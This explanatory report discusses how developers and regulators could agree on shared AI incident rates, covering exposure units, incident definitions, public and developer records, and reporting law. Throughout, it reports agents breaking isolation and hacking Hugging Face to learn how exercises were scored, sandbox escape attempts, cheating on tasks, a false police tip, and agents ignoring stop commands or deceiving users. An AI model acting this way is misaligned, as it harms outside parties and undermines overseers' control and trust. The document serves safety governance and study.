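# Shared estimates of AI incident rates for safety planning by developers and regulators

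## What a shared planning figure is

A shared planning figure is a failure rate that several organisations agree to use in their safety decisions, whatever each privately believes the true rate to be. Such figures are common in industries where serious failures are so rare that no single operator sees many of them. The US nuclear regulator uses the failure rates in Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* in its risk models of power plants. Harrison writes in *Risk* that decision makers on Britain's railways have used one Safety Risk Model for over two decades to set priorities and weigh the costs of precautions against their benefits. Aviation authorities estimate how often aircraft on neighbouring routes over the North Atlantic would collide and compare the result with a rate they have agreed to tolerate.

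Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have to plan for failures of their systems. Many of these failures involve agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as browsing the web or running code, with little supervision. In July 2026, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, about 700 agents created by OpenAI hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent got into an Australian national healthcare database. After events like these, a company deciding whether to restart training and a government deciding whether to legislate both want to know how soon to expect the next one.

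### Events, exposure and period

Suppose that three developers run agents for their customers. At the end of one quarter (the numbers are invented) their records look like this:

| Developer | Incidents | Agent-hours | Rate per million agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 400,000 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 500,000 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1,000,000 | 3 |

The three developers defined an incident beforehand, in writing, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permissions. The agent-hours measure exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. The group's incident rate is its incidents divided by its exposure, which was 3 per million agent-hours in that quarter.

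An incident count is nearly impossible to interpret without the exposure. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) gives four explanations for why reported AI harms might double in a year: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Each calls for a different policy, and they can't be told apart from the count alone. Santoro treats self-driving cars as an exception because regulators can see both the crashes and the miles driven.

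The period matters too, because the systems change and some incidents are discovered late. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that Anthropic detected it only in late September. A count of July incidents made at the end of August would have missed it.

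Developer B's record shows why organisations might want a common figure. It gives a rate of zero, but B should not plan on zero. If all three developers had a rate of 3 per million, and incidents occurred independently, B would expect 0.3 incidents in the quarter and would see none about 74 percent of the time. A, whose record looks worst, would see two or more in roughly a third of quarters. The three records are therefore compatible with the developers being equally safe, but also with A being a good deal less safe than C, and three events are too few to tell which is true.

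These organisations also have a practical reason to share a figure, since their decisions depend on one another. If A staffs its response team for one incident a year and the regulator expects one a month, the two will disagree about almost every safeguard, and they may not notice that their different estimates are the cause. A developer under commercial pressure can also usually find some reason to prefer the lower figure. Agreeing on the number before anyone knows whose product it will delay reduces that temptation.

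However, if A's agents really are worse, a common rate of 3 understates A's incident rate and overstates C's, which gives C less reason to spend money on staying better. Partial pooling addresses this by estimating each developer's rate from both its own record and the group's, with more weight on the group's when the developer has little data. It is harder to remove the risk that an error in the shared figure will affect everyone who uses it at once, whereas separate estimates would at least have been wrong in different directions.

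### Estimate, target, cautious assumption, forecast

A number such as 3 per million can play four roles, and people who have different roles in mind will argue past each other.

An estimate expresses a belief about the actual rate. The table gives 3 per million, but with only three events, a standard 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 8.8 per million. An estimate should change in response to better data or better analysis, not because of the burden of acting on it.

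A target is the rate that the parties judge tolerable, say 1 per million. They set it by weighing harm against the benefits of use and the cost of precautions, and it would stay at 1 per million even if next quarter's agents failed ten times as often. Established risk management keeps targets separate from estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, taken from international standards, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, estimates likelihood and severity in a separate analysis, and then compares the results with the criteria. When an organisation confuses targets with estimates, its safety document usually presents an aspiration of 1 per million as if it were a measurement.

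A cautious assumption is a number deliberately set high. Engineers who cannot tell whether the rate is 3 or 8 might size their monitoring team for 10, because idle reviewers are less of a problem than a missed break-in. They need not believe the rate is that high. But if their reason for choosing 10 gets lost, a later reader may mistake it for the estimate, add a safety margin and arrive at 30. An insurer who priced a policy from that figure would overcharge, and a regulator might ban something tolerable.

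A forecast predicts a future rate. If the three developers plan to release a more capable model next quarter and let agents run longer without review, they might forecast 6 per million while agreeing that 3 per million describes the last quarter well. Estimates and forecasts probably differ much more for AI than for industrial equipment. Idaho National Laboratory used fifteen years of plant data in its 2020 update, which makes sense when next year's pumps are much like last year's. Records of AI agents from even one year ago mostly describe models that developers have since replaced.

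The parties can take a planning figure from the estimate, the cautious assumption or the forecast, provided they write down which one they used. They should not take it from the target, because they would then be planning as if the safeguards had already worked. Suppose the three developers and their regulator agree on 5 incidents per million agent-hours. C may privately believe the rate is 1 per million and still use 5 in joint decisions. If the developers expect a combined 2 million agent-hours next quarter, they should prepare for ten incidents. Meeting the target of 1 per million would mean having no more than two, so either new safeguards have to prevent eight of the ten or the developers have to keep some agents off the tasks where incidents are most likely.

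### Who would use it

Six kinds of organisation make decisions that turn on how often AI systems fail.

- Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to run and when to halt training or start it again. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, as CNA reports. How far those two measures lower the rate of escapes is the sort of thing one would want to know before making that decision.
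- Businesses that deploy the models choose which one to buy, how much access to give an agent and how much of its work a person will check. They often have to judge from observed performance, since developers disclose little about how they train their models, a point made in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).
- Regulators decide which events a developer must report and which ones deserve an investigation. A threshold can easily miss its purpose. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from a think tank on AI governance.
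- Public safety institutes are government bodies that test models and write technical guidance. They have limited staff and must choose which behaviours to test for first. In the United States the work sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which plans new guidance on AI incidents and a standing community to exchange lessons, as reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.
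- Independent assessors test models or audit safeguards from outside the company. They need a rough rate just to design a test: a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 99 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs.
- Insurers decide whether to cover AI losses at all, at what premium and on condition of which controls. A premium is, roughly, expected frequency times expected cost, plus a margin. Santoro notes that The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, already treats AI liability as an emerging risk.

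These parties do not all need the same rate. An insurer cares about harmful events per policy per year, while a developer's security team would rather have attempted escapes per thousand training runs, including attempts that harmed nobody. A single number for "AI incidents" would serve neither, so a shared planning figure will probably be a short list of rates, each for one kind of event and one kind of use.

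### What exists for AI in late 2026

News searches covering October to December 2026 found no incident rate that several developers, or developers and a regulator, maintain together. One may still exist, because the searches did not cover research papers and companies could be keeping such a figure private. Several parts of such a figure are public.

Definitions have advanced the most. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. A near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable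 or imminent risk of one. The guidance excludes actions that an attacker has directed, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, so its category is narrower than "incident" in the broad sense of any event in which an AI system causes harm or exceeds its permissions.

The many available counts of AI incidents differ by orders of magnitude. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. The article also gives the writer's personal tally of more than 80, which deserves some caution because the writer co-founded Mitiga, a security vendor. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

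All of these numbers could be correct. The largest includes any action that independent evaluators would consider problematic, in internal tests as well as real use, and most of those incidents caused no known harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In adversarial tests where escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) was the only way to complete the task, Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 attempts. It is a mistake to be alarmed by the tens of thousands or reassured by the 30 without dividing each count by the amount of testing or use behind it. Help Net Security's figures for the public AI Incident Database, 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, also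 come with no measure of use.

Some published numbers are true rates, but they come from tests. The assessor Gray Swan runs new models through its own benchmarks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for example, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0 percent of the time in November 2026. That rate has a proper denominator, but one made up of situations that Gray Swan designed. The same agent might cheat paying customers far less often or, for some kinds of work, more often.

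A project that Santoro advises may be the closest thing in use to a shared estimate of incident rates. The AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and the non-profit Arcadia Impact are trying to sort incident types into phases, from rare to endemic, by estimating the rate of harm and the scale of deployment. The project was still an attempt when Santoro described it in April 2026. He also judged that none of the official reporting efforts he had looked at in the European Union, at the OECD and in US health care had solved the problem of exposure.

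Developers hold most of the missing data. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made this point on 28 October 2026 when he proposed a voluntary international pilot for incident reporting, and CNA quotes him adding that governments and businesses also encounter serious failures as users. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and could conceivably compare records at those meetings. Even complete records from those companies would miss some incidents, because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer seeing the use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such models and the agents built on them urgently need their own independent reporting.

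### From parts to a figure

To turn these parts into a planning figure, the parties first have to write down which events count and what unit of exposure they will divide by, because every later number depends on those choices. Next they collect counts and correct them for the detection probability, the share of real incidents that somebody notices and reports. Pooling the records of several organisations then lets them calculate a rate even from a handful of events. Those records describe models already in use, so for a new model, a developer can replay samples of real use before release and count the failures. If an event has never happened, the parties can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from specialists.

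By that stage they will probably have several numbers that disagree. They have to settle on one and be able to defend it to anyone who preferred another. They can then use it in plans that cover more than one company, which must also allow for common-cause failure, where several systems or safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. They also need rules for revising the figure, because developers replace their models quickly. And they have to choose a body to hold the data, calculate the estimate and publish its revisions (the keeper), and decide what developers must disclose to it. It would be unwise to leave the choice of keeper until last, because if developers refuse to share exposure data, the keeper could publish little more than incident counts.

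## Defining the event and the unit of exposure

Investigators have examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face more closely than almost any other AI incident, but it is still unclear how many incidents it should count as. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises testing how well models can break into software, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents got onto an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the exercises were scored. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded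 four private code repositories.

### One incident or seven hundred

This was one incident if we count episodes. It was at least three if we count outside parties, because the agents also used an account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name and took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. The total is about 700 if we count attacking agents and about 1,200 if we count agents that broke their isolation. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents (an invented figure), the failure rate would be 1 in 30,000 counting episodes, about 1 in 43 counting attacking agents, or about 1 in 25 counting agents that broke their isolation.

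For a rate of break-ins, it seems better to count this attack as one incident and record 700 agents as its size, because the agents plainly influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined, some perhaps only briefly. Treating the 700 as independent events would give a very precise estimate of something that really happened once. There is some case for counting agents, since joining was not automatic. METR (2026) describes one that called the attack malicious in its reasoning and stayed out of it. The size also matters when planning for failures that affect many systems at once.

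The dates are harder to settle. OpenAI describes four stretches of activity:

- In May, agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.
- From 26 June, agents took administrator control of an internal server that supplied software packages, until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July.
- Between 8 and 13 July came the intrusion at Hugging Face.
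- From 9 July, and again on 19 July, agents acted against OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI treats the Hugging Face intrusion as the incident and the first two stretches as prior activity. It treats the actions against its own systems as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. That is a sensible way to explain how Hugging Face got hacked, but it doesn't settle how many incidents OpenAI had that summer. Another developer with the same logs might have divided the events into incidents differently.

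### A rule that two developers would apply alike

For break-outs by agents, the parties to a shared figure could start from something like this:

An incident is an episode in which an AI agent takes an action that its written permissions do not allow and that affects a system, account or person outside its assigned environment. Actions belong to one episode if they use the same unauthorised access, or access gained through it, with no break longer than 72 hours. An event during a test counts if its effects leave the test environment. Near misses go in a separate list.

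Under this rule the events in May, the June takeover and the July intrusion are three incidents, since OpenAI closed the June route and the agents found a new one. The July incident would continue past the 13th, however. Wijk and colleagues note that entries in the message-board data run to 19 July, and on that day a different OpenAI model used keys that the earlier agents had left behind. So the actions against OpenAI's infrastructure probably belong to the same incident as the attack on Hugging Face. If developers dislike that result, they can shorten the 72-hour window, but they have to do so before they know whose count will fall.

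*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident and assigns later lawsuits, fines and recalls to it. Its rule is to keep records apart when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This works well for an archive, but duplicates inflate an incident rate, so developers would do better to publish the count both with and without the doubtful merges. The European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, require firms to aggregate related incidents that share a root cause. This helps show whether a string of small failures adds up to a serious one, but it hides how often incidents happen. If agents escape through one weak server five times in a year, a planner needs to know about all five. Counting each incident separately, with a root-cause label,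 would serve both purposes.

Near misses need their own list because existing definitions of an incident differ on whether to count them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the public AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that occurred. An event's category therefore depends on the definition used. During the July episode, agents planted a substitute file on OpenAI's package server that other test runs could have picked up, and OpenAI found no evidence that any did. This was a near miss if an incident requires harm, but it was (part of) an incident if acting beyond one's permissions and affecting another system is enough. Adding near misses to the incident count would also reward developers for looking for fewer of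 them.

The Hugging Face agents were taking a test with some safeguards switched off, and OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have flagged their behaviour as unsafe. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. An escape from one simulated machine to another is a test result, but once the effects reach somebody outside, there seems to be little reason to exclude the event because the task was a test. Developers should divide test incidents by hours of testing, not by customers' use.

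It is better to grade each incident by severity than to count only severe ones, since the full damage often becomes clear only weeks later. The grades should be based on what a developer can observe. DORA's thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and losses of more than €100,000. Two engineers could apply those figures and agree, but they would need a further scale to do the same with the EU AI Act's wording, "serious harm to a person's health".

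The parties can test whether different people apply a rule the same way. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures of the computer services that run AI models. Two raters independently labelled about a fifth of the cases by cause, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. Five engineers then labelled about 31 cases each. When the researchers relabelled a sample of 31, the labels matched about 90 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. Agreement is lower where the categories require more judgement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports on 1,331 incidents involving children, 150 of which were double-coded. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on which cases were the worst.

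In both studies, the raters received a list of incidents that someone had already separated. Two developers sharing a planning figure must first identify the separate incidents in their logs. A fairer trial would give both developers the same raw logs and compare how many incidents each finds.

### Where definitions and data run out

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested written criteria on real cases. They built a flowchart of eight criteria drawn from AI law and from practice in fields such as public health and finance. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether the event shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether the event was a near miss with wider implications. They then applied the flowchart to ten incidents, as in a tabletop exercise, to find at which step each would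 have triggered a response and on what evidence, and varied the facts to see when the result would change. By the flowchart's criteria, five incidents needed international escalation, two deserved an alert and three were screened out.

The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, but less well for harm that accumulates. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, so an assessor who rated each image separately would never reach the threshold of 4. Gomez and colleagues say that grouping the images brought the case over the threshold, but also that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. These statements are hard to reconcile,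 and a second team could easily have classified the case differently.

Some harms can't be counted as incidents because they have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition and suggest handling it as banks handle fraud losses, by watching for an abnormal rise above a baseline. Some entries on a shared list of planning figures should therefore be the percentage of users affected in a given week, since an incident rate would require inventing boundaries between events.

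The gaps in data would remain even with a better definition. A developer can't tell that its incident shares a cause with a competitor's unless somebody sees both records. Even published figures may not combine. For example, Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations, which overlaps with OpenAI's mental-health categories but isn't the same thing. A developer may also see its model give dangerous help and never learn whether anyone came to harm, while a hospital or police force sees the harm but not the conversation. In one of the ten cases, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, but nobody has identified the operator or the underlying model. One could add that incident to a global count but not to any developer's rate, because nobody knows whose exposure to divide it by.

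The people who designed the flowchart judged only ten incidents, which were chosen to cover different kinds of risk, so the results are not enough to estimate how often such criteria fail. But it is fairly clear from them that the problem starts before anyone sets a threshold, with what the parties have defined and what they can observe.

### What to divide by

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that makes the choice of exposure explicit: in a specified group with a specified opportunity for harm, how many events of a specified kind occur in a specified period? In the paper's worked example, the group is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage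 them.

The template also helps reveal mismatched units. The AI Incident Database had two entries that matched this question in 2024 and twelve in 2025. But some entries describe whole populations of users, and Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the twelve represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Dividing twelve entries by a number of conversations would give a meaningless rate, because the numerator must also count conversations.

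Sometimes only a small share of the agents in use have an opportunity to cause a given kind of incident. The agents that looked for ways to cheat on ExploitGym were usually ones whose exercise was impossible, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of target programs had that defect. If OpenAI had run twice as many agents on easy clerical work that month, its incident rate per agent-hour would have been much lower, even though no agent would have been safer. Where the records allow it, a better denominator for this sort of break-out would be the agents that had a blocked task and a connection to other systems, rather than all agents.

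Santoro makes an exception to his denominator problem for self-driving cars. Their exposure can be measured in miles, which lets a regulator compare crash rates between companies. Motorway miles are safer than city miles, but the unit is at least the same for every company. Hiring software has no such unit. An estimated 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking systems, but calculating an incident rate would require the number of individual decisions that AI shapes, which nobody knows.

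Health care is Santoro's hardest case, and he considers three denominators for it. The first is the model inference, which is any output the system produces. A single hospital stay can generate hundreds of these, most never seen by a clinician, and nobody can trace a patient's injury to a particular one using current records. The second is the AI-assisted decision, where the system recommends something and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these with better logging, but the resulting rate would still not show that the AI caused the bad outcomes. The third is the patient encounter in which some AI system was active. This is the easiest to approximate, but it gives a trivial use the same weight as a decisive one. The same injuries yield a different rate under each denominator, and Santoro adds that each implies a different view of who is responsible. He would also break down whichever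 rate is used by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an average can hide a group that fares much worse.

### Tasks or hours

General-purpose agents raise the same difficulty in a form that changes from one quarter to the next. Take an invented developer whose customers give its agents longer jobs in the second period:

| | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 8 | 12 |
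| Tasks | 4 million | 4 million |
| Hours per task | 2.5 | 5 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 2 | 3 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The rate per task has risen by half, while the rate per agent-hour has fallen by a quarter. A customer who hands over a job now runs a greater risk than before, even though each hour of agent activity carries less, because jobs take longer. If the rate had stayed at 0.8 incidents per million agent-hours, the longer jobs would have produced sixteen incidents instead of twelve. The agents may have become safer, or most of the danger may lie in the first hour, when an agent discovers what it can reach.

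The difference matters most in a forecast. If the developer expects another 4 million tasks next period, each lasting 10 hours, it should prepare for 12 incidents at 3 per million tasks, but 24 at 0.6 per million agent-hours. To choose between the two units, it can compare short and long tasks within one period. If ten-hour tasks fail about twice as often as five-hour tasks, risk grows with time and hours are the better unit, whereas if both fail equally often, tasks are better. With only twenty incidents, the comparison will be rough. Even the changes in the table could be due to chance. With a constant rate per task, the second period would get twelve or more of the twenty incidents about a quarter of the time, and with a constant rate per hour, it would get twelve or fewer about a third of the time.

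Developers also count messages, users and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which could serve as units of exposure instead of tasks or hours.

| Unit | Decision it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | How many of a chatbot's replies to check | An agent may act for hours on one message |
| Tasks | Whether to delegate a kind of job, and at what price | Jobs grow longer as models improve |
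| Agent-hours | How many people to have on call for a fleet of agents | Faster agents do more in an hour, and waiting time counts too |
| Tokens | How much automated monitoring of transcripts to buy | Models use very different amounts of text for the same work |
| Users | How many people a harm may reach, or what an insurer should charge per customer | Light and heavy use look the same |

For agents, I would make agent-hours the common unit and have developers report tasks beside them, so that anyone can convert.

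 A regulator that compares companies should fix the main unit in advance, or each company will report whichever rate fell.

Not every party can measure the unit of exposure it wants. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence for exposure in four tiers: direct measurement from an authoritative source, a combination of partial sources, a range from experts, and abstention. They abstain when the experts cannot agree or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. A developer can measure agent-hours directly from its own logs. A regulator without those logs would have to estimate them from surveys and company announcements, and for some kinds of use it may have to abstain.

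## Collecting incident counts

Estimating an incident rate requires finding incidents, as well as defining them and choosing a unit of exposure. In the public record, journalists usually find them. The AI Incident Database takes its entries from news coverage and from reports that anyone can submit. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls that when he began building it in 2018, he hoped companies and governments would keep and share their own collections. That has mostly not happened, so the database still depends on what reporters and volunteers notice.

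### The public record

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that incident databases built from news coverage, including the OECD's AI Incident Monitor, favour events that are novel, emotive or deadly. If an agent deletes a small firm's files, the incident will probably never appear in them. The OECD monitor also does not record how much people use the systems.

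Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the incidents that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026, but an incident added in April may have happened the previous year. Quarterly counts from the database should therefore use the date of the event, and counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow as more incidents are added.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. It has no incidents of its own, so adding its totals to the database's would count the same events twice. Reliable severity ratings would be useful to a planner, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the tracker's ratings. Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version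 of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as they had agreed with each other, on all five of the tracker's classification schemes. However, 0.31 is a low standard, and the team had rewritten part of the model's instructions using the same ten incidents. For now, the tracker is better for finding incidents of a certain type than for counting severe ones.

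Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to get around the press altogether. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. Many people who see an agent do this post a screenshot on X. The team searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They then narrowed the results in stages:

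| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

In one of these incidents, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring repeated commands to stop. The AI Incident Database included only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, so the method finds ones that news-based collections miss.

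Calculating an incident rate would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed, including the uneventful ones that nobody posts about. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't provide this number. Dividing their 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts gives about 0.4 percent, but this isn't how often AI systems scheme, because a search and a filter picked out those posts for looking like complaints about AI misbehaving. If twice as many people had posted vague complaints, the percentage would have halved without any change in the systems.

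The count of 698 is also less certain than it looks. Of these incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Two human reviewers who scored 52 posts agreed fairly well (0.70 on the same kind of kappa), but even modest disagreement matters when three-quarters of the incidents barely qualified. Some screenshots may be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder may just have misunderstood its instructions. Other incidents go unreported because professional developers often can't post their employer's transcripts and many users wouldn't recognise scheming. The team thinks the true number is almost certainly higher.

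The trend in incidents may be more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. This is some evidence that the increase wasn't just due to people talking about scheming more. But several new agents came out in those months, and people may have used agents far more or become better at documenting what went wrong.

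### What developers and assessors disclose

Developers can see failures that never reach X or a newspaper. The question is how many of them they pass on. The assessor METR keeps a catalogue of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and in June 2026 METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44. They came from three places:

- METR found 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. It picked those that looked most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating.
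- It took 24 from public documents, and believes most of these happened in real use. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that it publishes with new models, and the other three from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment of February and March 2026 shared two, anonymously.

Ranking developers by their public entries would show which companies publish detailed accounts, not how often their agents misbehave. Anthropic has seven times as many public entries as OpenAI, and no other developer has any. The companies also contributed surprisingly few incidents privately, only two, even though they had agreed to be assessed and METR withheld their names. They may have had few other cases that met the description, but we can't tell from the catalogue.

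A company deciding what its monitors should look for would learn more from how the catalogue describes and grades incidents than from the total. METR grades every incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid being noticed). Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from ordinary checks up to an active human investigation. A language model then ranks incidents within each tier. By this grading, 25 of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

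METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is encouraging, but incidents in which an agent did erase its logs would be the least likely to be catalogued. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

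None of this yields an incident rate. METR knows how many runs its own tests involved, but the 18 cases were hand-picked, so they don't give the total number of failures in those runs. For the cases from real use, only the developers know how much the models were used. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which is sensible because misbehaviour rates in such tests depend mostly on how hard the tester tries.

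### What the law requires

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps because it doesn't rely on companies volunteering bad news. Four sets of rules matter most for companies that build frontier models. The two American rows give the terms of the state laws themselves.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | No routine publication |
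| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report |

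None of the four appears to require developers to report their exposure, so a regulator could not calculate an incident rate from the reports alone, even if they were complete.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems came into force on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. But the Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the sections that define which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, those sections apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Regulators will probably receive few reports before December 2027, because the category of system that the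 duty refers to will not have taken effect. Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their makers substantially modify them.

The reports will also go to different authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes a duty to notify national market surveillance authorities, of which the EU has many. The Omnibus moved some cases to the AI Office in Brussels, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. Reports about an OpenAI chatbot would therefore go to the AI Office, while reports about a hospital tool that another firm built on the same OpenAI model would normally go to a national authority. Counting that model's failures will require both sets of reports, with the model named in each.

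The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Code of Practice sets out how developers who sign it will comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption or death is enough to require a report. The developer sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

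Signatories also have to look beyond their own logs by monitoring press reports, research and incident databases, and by giving users and other companies a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Signatories' reports to the authorities have to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. These details would help a regulator tell incidents apart and spot causes that developers share. In late 2025, the institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had private ones, since OpenAI told the institute that it had protocols specifically for AI safety incidents.

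California's reporting threshold is higher than the EU's. SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack fell short of this threshold, but it may well have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code. A planner who counted such attacks from mandatory reports would therefore get zero for California in July 2026 and perhaps one for Europe.

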